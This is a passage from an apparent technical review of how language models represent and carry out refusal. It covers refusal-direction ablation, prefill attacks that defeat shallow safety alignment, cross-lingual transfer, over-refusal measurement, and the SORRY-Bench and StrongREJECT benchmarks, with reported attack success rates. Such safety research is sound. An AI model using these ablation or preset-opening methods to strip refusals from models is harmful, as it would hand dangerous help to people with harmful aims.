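This holds only at the layer where the removal happens. Suppose an early layer writes a signal of 4 along $v$, and a later layer writes half of the signal along $v$ into $r$. The model normally ends up with 2 along $r$. If the experimenter removes $v$ before the later layer, the signal along $r$ falls to 0, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

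Wollschläger and colleagues took the difference-in-means direction in Gemma 2 2B and an optimised refusal direction perpendicular to it, and removed each in turn while the model processed 128 harmful instructions. Removing either direction reduced the other's presence in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ under study,

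$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(\tilde x^{(l)}_{\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(\tilde x^{(l)}_{\lambda}, \mu)$$

where $\tilde x^{(l)}_{\mu}$ is the activation when the experimenter has removed $\mu$ from this layer and all earlier ones. Removing one direction must leave the other exactly as visible as before, including any effects that pass through later layers.

In practice the search only penalises departures from this condition, at the last token of the prompt. It still found several such directions. Each stopped more refusals than random directions did, though each further direction had less effect. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed several together in Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose with every added direction, and with four it was higher than when they removed the difference in means. Removing several differences in means taken from different layers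 brought no such gain. These results are better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are, because the effects of the directions accumulate.

Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions on the same target answers, which they had generated with the help of the difference in means. They acknowledge that this may keep the method from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Optimisation can also find directions that change refusal when an experimenter manipulates them but that the model never uses. To check for this, they trained adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes stopped refusal on 36% of prompts, about as often as removing that direction did. Inputs can therefore influence the direction, though the model may not rely on it for ordinary requests.

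### Harmfulness and refusal

Two directions can also be separate because they belong to successive steps. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template that follows it. The informative cases are the models' mistakes, in which they accept a harmful instruction or refuse a harmless one.

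Activations mostly tracked harm at the end of the instruction and the decision to refuse at the end of the template. Harmful requests that the model answered had activations like those of other harmful requests at the first position, but like those of answered harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and refused harmful requests at the second.

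Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness and refusal directions as differences in mean activations. In Llama 2, they took the two directions from different token positions, and the cosine similarity between them averaged about 0.1. In GPT-OSS-20B, they took both from the end of the instruction, and the directions nearly coincided. The choice of positions explains much of the disagreement between the two results. It also makes the figure of 0.1 weaker evidence that the directions are distinct, because activations at two different tokens can differ for reasons unrelated to harm.

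A behavioural test gives stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The correct answer was affirmative for harmful requests and "No" for harmless ones. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests shifted the model's answer towards the affirmative, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", so the two directions have different effects. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm largely unchanged. This is less certain, because if that direction makes words such as "No" more likely, as they suggest, it could mask a change in judgement.

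The harmfulness directions varied across risk categories, while the refusal directions were similar. One reading is that several harm signals feed into a shared refusal signal. The model would then represent harm along many directions upstream, but removing a single direction downstream could still be enough to stop refusal. Harmfulness and refusal directions could also both cause refusal without being independent mechanisms. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests produced refusals up to 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction did so up to 100% of the time, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

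A model can also keep a representation of refusal after it has stopped refusing. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests, the harmfulness signal barely changed, and they report similar results for the refusal signal.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm. A request may be incomplete, require an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person with a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over missing information or abilities.

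Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the model answered 200 test prompts, half of which the unmodified model refused. In Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% of the harmless ones. The style of refusal varied by direction. For example, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the one for humanising requests made the model stress that it isn't human.

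The paper describes the directions as a single control knob. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because directions that all make a model refuse nearly everything can't differ much in their refusal rates. However, the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal was the same at lower strengths, though the non-safety directions took effect somewhat more gradually. One exception is the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which left refusal at 50% of harmful prompts and 47% of harmless ones, about where it started.

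Removal brought out larger differences. The table gives the share of originally refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety requests | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Best of the 11 single-category directions | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

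One direction computed from the mixture had a much larger effect than most of the category directions, and geometry helps explain why. If 11 unit vectors all have pairwise similarities of 0.5, their average has a similarity of $\sqrt{6/11}$, or about 0.74, with each of them. Averaging keeps what the categories share and dilutes what is specific to each, including its subject matter. The same 11 vectors have a stable rank of only $11/6$, about 1.8, so 11 distinct directions can still share one large component.

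Joad and colleagues found a similar overlap when they used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features associated with refusal appeared in every category, while others appeared in only one or a few.

The first row of the table is harder to explain. Joad and colleagues also write that removing the safety direction makes refusals of safety requests collapse and leaves 30% to 50% of refusals in the non-safety categories. That doesn't fit with the 1.8% to 14.1% on the pooled prompts. Other work on the same Gemma model stopped most refusals by removing one direction. The low figures therefore probably reflect how these particular directions were estimated, from 32 prompts of each type, more than how Gemma refuses.

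### Fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues machine-translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages and tested whether a refusal direction from one language would work in the rest. Removing a direction derived from German, Chinese or Thai made Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B comply with about 90% or more of harmful requests in nearly every language. An English direction also transferred in a wider set of models that included Yi, and adding a direction restored refusals in most languages. Directions from different languages were nearly parallel.

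Yoruba was the exception, where the unmodified models already complied with 56.6% to 82.9% of harmful requests. Removing the English direction from Gemma raised its compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, so some of its refusals there depended on that direction.

Because the requests were translations of one another, the experiment varied the language and held the subject matter fixed. It shows that refusal in these models doesn't require a separate direction for each language, but it can't show whether each reason to refuse requires its own.

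A model can use the same refusal direction across languages and still refuse harmful requests less often in some of them. Unmodified Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 29.2% in Korean. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to poorer separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. Separation doesn't fully explain the gaps, at least when measured on a scale where 1 means perfectly separated clusters. Llama scored 0.50 in English, about 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba, but it complied with 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 82.9% in Yoruba.

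### Removing several directions at once

Measuring the removal count requires deleting several directions together. Winninger (2026) did this in a July workshop paper, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, for one Qwen 2.5 model and four sizes of Qwen 3, a family of reasoning models. A model judged whether their answers to HarmBench requests were harmful.

| Model | No removal | 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
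|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Attack success mostly rises with the number of directions removed, and the two small dips between one and three directions are within the margin of error. Removing one direction works well in the smaller models and poorly in the larger ones. In the 14B model, attack success is only 19% even with five directions removed.

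Removing up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of the 8B and 14B models unchanged, which rules out general fragility as the explanation for the effect of removing refusal directions from those models. In the 1.7B model, removing random directions raised attack success from 22% to 45%, so fragility may explain part of the effect there.

The evidence that the extra directions are refusal directions is weaker. When Winninger added them to harmless requests in Qwen 3 8B, the first caused refusals. The second caused some but soon turned the output into nonsense, and the other three had no clear effect. Those three would fail the test for a concept cone, which requires both removal and addition to work. Removal was also much less effective without the first direction, so the five do not contribute equally.

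The number of directions also depends on the method. In Qwen 3 8B, Winninger's method passed 50% attack success with three directions. With five directions, the cone search of Wollschläger and colleagues reached only 34%, and a method that groups harmful requests by topic reached 37%. The result for the 14B model could mean that refusal has many more than five dimensions or that none of the methods found the right directions. That model's score on a general knowledge test also fell after removal, which Winninger couldn't explain.

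The harmless requests in this study covered the same topics as the harmful ones. Petrov's removals had almost no effect when the requests were matched this way. Removing one direction still reached 77% in Qwen 2.5 7B, so matching topics doesn't always make removal ineffective. We don't know whether the matching contributed to the poor results in the larger models.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) combined removing directions with adding them in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions at which both kinds of control stop improving, and count a response as a success only if it is coherent. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, one direction was enough to control refusal of harmful requests, and directions extracted by different methods worked about equally well. These results fit a control count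 above one and a removal count of one.

However, five directions did not reliably control refusals when the model was instructed to refuse everything, including harmless questions. The model may be following an instruction rather than reacting to harm, so other parts of it could be involved. The failure does not prove that more than five directions exist. The five may have been the wrong ones, and removing three or more from the Qwen model began to damage its text.

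### Over-refusal

Over-refusal may involve more directions than refusal of harmful requests. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B ordinary tasks on alarming text, such as translating a sentence or judging its tone. They needed more principal components (the perpendicular directions of greatest variation) to capture 80% of the variance in the model's activations for over-refusals than for refusals of harmful requests.

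They also computed a direction for each task and measured how much of the full set of directions the best single direction captured. It captured 79.7% for harmful requests and 46.9% for over-refusals. If these are shares of squared length, as is usual, the stable ranks are about 1.3 and 2.1. The gap is 32.8 points in Llama but only 4.3 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 6.2 in Gemma 3 4B, so the finding is strong only for Llama.

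More components do not necessarily mean more mechanisms for refusing. Llama's activations clustered by task, and over-refused requests stayed in their task's cluster, close to requests that the model answered. Some of the variance among over-refusals therefore reflects differences between tasks, such as translating and judging tone.

Maskey and colleagues conclude that removing one general refusal direction is the wrong remedy for over-refusal. Their results support this, since removing it cut over-refusal from 55% to 25% but cut refusal of harmful requests even more, from 65% to 20%. However, removing this one direction still eliminated more than half of the over-refusals, so the removal test shows a smaller difference between the two kinds of refusal than the variance does.

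### What a dimension count says about a model family

If deleting one direction stops refusal and the text stays coherent, the removal count for those requests is one, however many directions represent refusal or could control it. More generally, a successful removal sets an upper bound on the removal count, but a failed removal does not, as the differences between methods in Qwen 3 8B illustrate.

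A single number can't represent a model family, because results can differ widely between its models. With one direction removed, attack success in Qwen 3 ranged from 73% in the 1.7B model to 6% in the 14B model. Comparing a small Qwen model with a large Llama model could therefore lead someone to mistake an effect of size for an effect of the developer's training. A fair comparison needs models of similar size, the same requests, the same way of finding directions and the same threshold for success. It can support a statement such as "removing one direction leaves more refusal in this model than in that one", but it wouldn't explain the difference, since families also differ in architecture and training data.

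Differences in protocol can affect results as much as the differences between models that researchers want to measure. Removing one direction from Llama 3.1 8B stopped only about half of refusals in the preprint on GPT-OSS, but nearly all of them in experiments by Wang, Wang and colleagues.

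## How many output tokens refusal reaches

Deleting directions shows how refusal depends on a model's activations, but not how long refusal lasts once the model has started to answer. In 2024, Qi and colleagues measured this in two ways. They compared the probabilities that a chat model and its base version assign to each token of a harmful answer, to see how much post-training changed the model's predictions at each position. They also fixed the first tokens of the answer and let the chat model continue, to test whether the change was large enough to bring back a refusal.

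### Divergence at each token

Both tests need harmful answers that a chat model would almost never write itself. Qi and colleagues took the 330 instructions in HEx-PHI, a benchmark covering 11 kinds of harmful use, and generated the answers with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. The chat model and the base model then read the same answers. At each position $k$, the divergence between them is

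$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that point, and $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. This is the KL divergence that also appears in the reinforcement-learning objective. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

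Suppose that at each position a model can only refuse or continue with the harmful answer. At the first token, the chat model refuses with probability 0.98 and the base model with probability 0.10, so

$$D_1 = 0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.10} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.90} \approx 2.16 \text{ nats}$$

At the tenth token, after nine tokens of harmful text, the chat model's probability of refusing is 0.12 and the base model's is still 0.10:

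$$D_{10} = 0.12 \ln\frac{0.12}{0.10} + 0.88 \ln\frac{0.88}{0.90} \approx 0.002 \text{ nats}$$

The divergence has fallen about a thousandfold, and the chat model now behaves almost like the base model.

In both Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues plot this as curves but set no threshold for calculating a depth in tokens for either model. The idea originated with these curves, but they are weak evidence about current models because the two models tested date from 2023 and 2024.

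Changing only the opening of an answer can greatly reduce harmful answers, because base models already continue a refusal once one has begun. The Llama-2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the experimenters made its answers begin with a short refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. For Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Post-training could therefore produce good scores on plain harmful requests by teaching a model only how to open its answers.

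Divergence counts every change in the probabilities, including changes that have nothing to do with refusal. If the base model is evenly split between two wordings of the same refusal and the chat model gives one of them a probability of 98%, the divergence is 0.60 nats, although both models are certain to refuse. *EOPSA* (2026) attributes 48.3% of the divergence between a student model and its teacher during safety training to safety-related tokens, and most of the rest to function words and style. The share may differ for a chat model and its base version, but a high divergence curve alone can't show that refusal reaches far into an answer.

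A low curve can also be misleading, because small differences add up over many tokens. Suppose a chat model has a 2% chance of breaking off at each token and the base model has a 0.1% chance. The divergence is only 0.04 nats per token, about a fiftieth of the first-token figure above. But over 50 tokens, the chat model would break off 64% of the time and the base model 5%.

### Why training favours the opening

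Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a formal definition of shallow alignment. For any tolerances $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, there must be positions $t_1 \le t_2$ such that

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_{\text{aligned}}\big] < \varepsilon_1 \;\text{ for } t < t_1, \qquad \big\|p_{\text{aligned}} - p_{\text{base}}\big\| < \varepsilon_2 \;\text{ for } t > t_2$$

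where each $p$ is a distribution over the next token, given the request and the answer so far. Before $t_1$ the model closely follows the answers in its training data, and after $t_2$ it is back to the base model's behaviour.

The definition puts no upper limit on $t_2$. If every answer is at most 300 tokens long, any model meets the second condition with $t_2 = 300$, because there are no later tokens. To compare two models, an experimenter would have to fix $\varepsilon_2$ and report the smallest $t_2$ that meets the condition for each, and a different $\varepsilon_2$ could change the ranking.

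The definition comes with an explanation of why training produces this shape. The gradient of the SFT loss with respect to a target token's score (the number the model turns into a probability $p$) is $-(1-p)$. Its size is therefore 0.9 for a token that the base model gives a probability of 0.1, but only 0.01 for a token at 0.99. The base model gives the opening of a refusal a low probability, but the rest is likely once the opening is there, so training mostly changes the opening. Lyu and colleagues derive a similar result for DPO.

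The proof by Lyu and colleagues assumes that the base model is almost certain of each later token. In Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, the measured probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, which they describe as a soft version of the assumption. At a probability of 0.5, the push is still 0.5, more than half as strong as at a probability of 0.1. The proof also covers only the start of training. It gives good reason to expect more change at early tokens, but it doesn't explain why later tokens would hardly change.

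The same arithmetic implies that examples in which an answer turns into a refusal partway through should have a strong effect, because the base model assigns a low probability to that change.

### Recovery after a preset opening

To test whether a chat model recovers from a harmful opening, Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of each harmful answer and let the model write the rest. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Without a supplied opening, Llama-2 7B Chat almost never gave a harmful answer.

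| Tokens fixed | Llama-2 7B Chat | Same model after training on mid-answer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Most of the effect comes from the first five tokens. The difference between 20 and 40 tokens is within the variation between runs. Gemma 7B's rate also rose quickly from near zero to over half. The remaining 43% of Llama-2's answers at 40 tokens aren't necessarily refusals, because they would include any harmful continuation that scored 4.

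*Any-Depth Alignment* extended the test from dozens of tokens to thousands. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and the researchers used the beginnings of these answers as openings. They counted a refusal if a stock refusal phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens.

With 25 tokens fixed, refusal on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including GPT-OSS. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% at 100 tokens. At 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests on four benchmarks. A version of Gemma trained on mid-answer refusals still refused 47% to 61%, so such training can extend refusal well past the opening, though refusal still depends on length.

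Subtracting these refusal rates from 100% does not give Qi's attack success rates. An answer can stay harmless without containing a stock phrase, and *Any-Depth Alignment* would count a refusal that starts 60 tokens after the opening as a failure to recover. Comparing recovery across model families requires using the same openings, number of tokens and definition of recovery for each family.

### Fifty models and many tries

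Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) ran the largest study of preset openings, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tested 50 open-weight models from six developers on 179 requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They used 23 strategies for writing an opening, with five versions of each, for a total of 115 attempts per request. An attempt counted as a success only if two judge models both rated the output as substantial help with the harmful request.

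Let $S(r,a) = 1$ if any of the five versions of strategy $a$ succeeds on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. With $\mathcal{R}$ the set of requests, the two summary figures are

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_a \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r} S(r,a), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r} \max_a S(r,a)$$

The score for the best single strategy can differ widely from the score that counts a request when any strategy works on it. If one strategy works only on the first of two requests and another works only on the second, each strategy scores 50% alone, but together they score 100%.

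Among six large recent models, the best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS 120B and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. The share of requests on which at least one strategy succeeded approached 100% for nearly all of the models. Qwen3-Next Thinking was more resistant. The best general strategy succeeded on about 32% of requests, and at least one strategy succeeded on 75%. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family, and in one Qwen3 reasoning series they were less resistant.

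A score that counts any of 115 tries would be high for many models even without openings, because sampling is random. If a model gives a harmful answer to a plain request only 1.5% of the time, the chance of at least one in 115 tries is

$$1 - 0.985^{115} \approx 82\%$$

Struppek and colleagues therefore also sent each plain request 115 times. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Openings could raise that rate by at most 17 percentage points, so DeepSeek-R1's score of nearly 100% with them is weak evidence about token depth. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most reliably in this baseline, so the openings must account for more of the rise in their scores.

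The figure for the best single strategy is also generous, because each strategy gets five tries per request and the best of the 23 is chosen after the results are known. The baseline is calculated the same way, by dividing the 115 plain answers into 23 groups of five and reporting the best group.

Counting any success is reasonable for a developer who wants to know whether a persistent user could get a harmful answer. It is less useful for measuring depth, which requires testing one kind of opening at several lengths with a fixed number of tries. Struppek and colleagues leave the effect of length to future work, so their results show that refusal in these models often fails after an opening, but not how many tokens the opening needs.

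### Whether the model still represents harm

*Any-Depth Alignment* tested whether these failures mean that a model no longer detects harm once its answer is under way. It used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes only the model's activations as input. The probe was trained on 20,000 benign and 10,000 harmful conversations, with activations sampled every 25 tokens.

When the researchers re-inserted the template's assistant markers partway through an answer, a probe on those markers distinguished harmful from benign conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy. It also flagged nearly all harmful answers in new benchmarks, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. Refusal had nearly disappeared at such depths, so a failure to refuse doesn't show that the model can no longer detect harm.

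This still doesn't show that the model detects harm while it writes. The separation was much weaker at the answer's tokens, and in Llama-3.1 8B it got worse as the answer grew. The probe shows what the model can compute from the text when a marker appears in the middle of an answer, which doesn't happen in ordinary use, and the marker itself may trigger the computation.

By that point the harm is also plain from the text. Two separate safety classifiers that read the request and a 500-token opening flagged 91% to 99.6% of cases. The probe could therefore be detecting harmful text in general rather than the model's judgement about what it should do.

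Behavioural evidence is more persuasive. When the researchers let Claude Sonnet 4 continue from re-inserted markers, its refusal rate returned to over 95%, even after a 500-token opening, so the model used the information as well as having it available. In a DeepSeek reasoning model with weaker safety training, the probe still worked almost perfectly, but re-inserting the markers brought back fewer refusals.

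Zhao and colleagues found that three chat models refused fewer harmful requests when the template lacked the markers after the instruction. Llama 3 8B refused 96.0% of them with the markers and 58.9% without. Post-training usually teaches models to refuse right after these markers, which may be why the markers bring refusal back later.

As with directional ablation, refusal rates alone aren't enough to tell whether a model has stopped detecting harm or still detects it but no longer refuses. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of disguised requests, points out that the first problem needs more or better safety data, while the second needs a repair to the link between detection and refusal. The researchers tried to tell the two apart with a probe but withdrew the result, partly because the evidence was only correlational.

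*HARC* (2026) looks for harm and refusal directions at the answer's tokens in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B, on the hypothesis that the models may still recognize harm there after refusal has failed. If they do, the harm signal is present during ordinary writing and not only at inserted markers. That would support the stronger claim if the result also held after preset openings and if changing the signal changed the answer.

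### The first token of a reasoning model

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that when a chat model doesn't reason first, its first tokens are the start of its reply. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its reply. "First token" can then mean the start of the reasoning or the start of the final answer, and the model can refuse at one but not the other.

In tests by Struppek and colleagues, several models given an opening at the start of their reasoning often wrote harmful content there and then refused in the final answer. The study counts these cases as successful attacks, while a test that scored only the final answer would count them as recoveries.

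The position of the opening also matters. When the opening was in its reasoning, GPT-OSS 120B gave harmful output for only 25% of requests, even counting a request if any attempt succeeded. Its much higher score in the main comparison comes from openings in the final answer. Those openings also lowered its accuracy on a mathematics test from 96.2% by 10 to 54 points, so it may have lost some refusals because its reasoning got worse in general.

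If the model decides whether to refuse while reasoning, depth should be measured from that decision. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for the decision in Qwen3 8B, OLMo 3 7B Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS 20B. They trained a probe on the activation at the first reasoning token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a refused prompt above an answered one, was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. They also tested harmful and benign prompts separately, to check that the probe did more than distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. A classifier that saw only the text of the first token did little better than chance. The signal appeared near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

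A prediction made early can still turn out wrong if the model changes course. To measure how often this happens, Ri and colleagues cut reasoning traces at several points and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If $q$ is the share of refusals among them, the variation is

$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all eight agree. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2. For comparison, $q = 0.95$ gives 0.19. Most prompts were therefore close to settled, though an average can hide a minority that were not. And 20% of a 2,000-token trace is 400 tokens, which is hardly shallow by the standards of the Llama-2 experiments.

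Turning reasoning on or off changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts. No model improved on both harmful and benign prompts. With reasoning on, three models complied more often and GPT-OSS refused more often. So in these models, reasoning mostly shifted the balance between refusal and over-refusal.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a more specific weakness in reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning smaller models trained on its outputs. They took refusal directions from ordinary chat models of the same base family and measured how strongly each token's activation pointed along them:

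$$S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_{l,t}\cdot v_l$$

where $h_{l,t}$ is the activation of token $t$ in layer $l$, $v_l$ is the refusal direction there, and $L$ is the number of layers. While reading a harmful prompt, the reasoning models partly tracked their chat counterparts. At the first token they wrote, their refusal signal dropped sharply and the chat models' did not.

To test whether this position affects the outcome, Yang and colleagues fixed a single safety-related word as the first reasoning token. Attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model. A few tokens at the start can therefore restore refusals as well as remove them. Longer safety openings were not consistently better.

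The experiment doesn't show that the drop in the signal causes the harmful answers, because a word about safety affects everything the model writes afterwards. The drop was also far smaller in the 7B model than in the 8B model, although the 7B model was less safe. Some of the benefit may come from a general shift towards refusing. An eight-token safety opening raised over-refusal on XSTest from 5.2% to 22.4% in the 8B model and from 13.2% to 38.0% in the 7B model.

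Other reasoning models lose the refusal signal later. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that the signal drops near the end of the reasoning in poorly aligned models, but drops little or not at all in Phi and the Qwen3 thinking models. Cutting the reasoning short reduced the drop and led to more refusals. Measuring depth from the same token in every reasoning model could therefore miss where refusal fails in some of them.

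### Staged and reasoning-based training

Newer training methods change more than the opening tokens of a response, but researchers measure the change in different ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* sorts preference pairs from easy to hard, trains on them in three stages and updates the reference model after each stage. The starting models no longer had their original refusals, so the experiment tests what DPO alone can teach. The paper measures depth by how much training lowers the log-probability of the unsafe answer's tokens. Averaged over positions 20 to 100, standard DPO lowered it by 3.3 and the staged version by 9.0.

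These numbers are not comparable with the divergence Qi and colleagues measure, which covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the base model gives an unsafe token a probability of 1%, and training lowers its log-probability by 9 nats, which reduces the probability to about one in 800,000. If the other tokens share the freed probability in proportion, the divergence is only 0.01 nats. Staged training clearly makes one harmful continuation less likely, but the model might still produce a different one.

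*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does use the full divergence. Its method first trains a reasoning model to assess a request before answering, then applies reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the safety assessment, harmlessness, consistency between reasoning and answer, and usefulness. After training, divergence from the original model stayed high throughout answers to safety prompts and was low on general ones. However, the training also teaches the model a new format for responding to harmful requests, in which it identifies the problem, explains it and suggests alternatives. That format would keep the divergence high at every position even if the model could not recover from a preset opening.

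In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the effect of training is still concentrated, but in a different place. The model writes a short assessment of the user's intent, commits to an explicit decision and then replies. Divergence builds up during the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades in the reply. Average safety on five multi-turn benchmarks, where a harmful request unfolds over several messages, rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. Over-refusal on XSTest also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

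Shallow refusal can therefore work well against users who can only send messages. When Ma and colleagues fixed the decision as a refusal, the reply was safe every time, even before the new training. But because the reply depends on the decision, the protection only holds when the model writes the decision itself, and an experimenter can prevent that by presetting the opening.

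## What SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT measure

Unlike ablation and preset openings, a benchmark only requires sending a fixed list of requests and having a judge score the answers, so the same test works on open and closed models. SORRY-Bench measures how often a model helps with potentially unsafe requests, and on which topics. StrongREJECT measures how useful a model's help would be to someone with a harmful aim.

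### The requests in SORRY-Bench

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) addresses the uneven coverage of topics in earlier datasets. Across ten of those datasets, requests about self-harm were less than a third as common as requests about fraud. Xie and colleagues merged the datasets' categories, used GPT-4 to sort the existing requests into the merged categories, and revised the list until four of the researchers agreed that it needed no more changes. The final list has 44 topics in four domains.

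| Domain | Topics | Share of the score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5 | 11% | Insults, defamation |
| Crimes and torts | 19 | 43% | Fraud, malware, terrorism |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 15 | 34% | Fake news, adult content, promoting a religion |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 5 | 11% | Medical, legal and financial advice |

Each topic has ten requests, for 440 in total. Only 26 match a request in the earlier datasets word for word. All 440 are instructions rather than questions, and Xie and colleagues tried to leave out requests that a model could answer safely.

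SORRY-Bench scores a model by its fulfilment rate, the share of requests it answers with substantial content that directly helps. An answer that opens with an apology and then helps counts as fulfilment. All other answers count as refusals, including nonsense and answers that agree to help but never do, so "refusal" here covers more than declining.

### Uneven refusal behind one average

Suppose a model refuses 95% of fraud requests and 50% of self-harm requests. Its overall refusal rate would be about 84% on a dataset with three fraud requests for every self-harm request, but 72.5% on a dataset with equal numbers of each. SORRY-Bench removes this distortion by giving every topic ten requests, although the weights still depend on how finely its taxonomy divides each subject. If Xie and colleagues had split fraud into two topics, it would count twice as much.

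Even a balanced average doesn't show where a model refuses. Claude 2.1 fulfilled 5.2% of the requests, or 23 of 440, and Xie and colleagues' detailed results show that it refused every request about hate speech and crime. All 23 must come from the remaining 200 requests, where its rate was 11.5%. On average, the models in the study fulfilled only 9% to 11% of requests about harassment, sexual crimes and child-related crimes, but 74% to 80% of requests for legal advice or for help promoting a religion or an ethical belief.

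With ten requests per topic, only large differences are reliable. A model that refuses all ten could still have a true fulfilment rate of up to 31% on that topic, based on the usual 95% confidence interval. The overall rate is much more precise, with a standard error of about two percentage points.

### Wording and test settings

Xie and colleagues also rewrote every request in 20 ways, which added 8,800 requests. The rewrites cover six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four encodings and five languages other than English. On the eight models they tested, technical vocabulary raised fulfilment by 8 to 19 points, and persuasion raised it in nearly every case. Phrasing the request as a question lowered fulfilment slightly in six of the models.

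One weakness of the score is that a low fulfilment rate can mean a model is unable to help rather than unwilling. When requests were translated from English into Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, Gemma 7B's fulfilment rate rose from 18% to between 73% and 78%, while Mistral 7B's fell from 67% to between 9% and 39%. Mistral's rate fell because it handled those languages badly and muddled answers count as refusals. Its rate on encoded requests was close to zero for the same reason.

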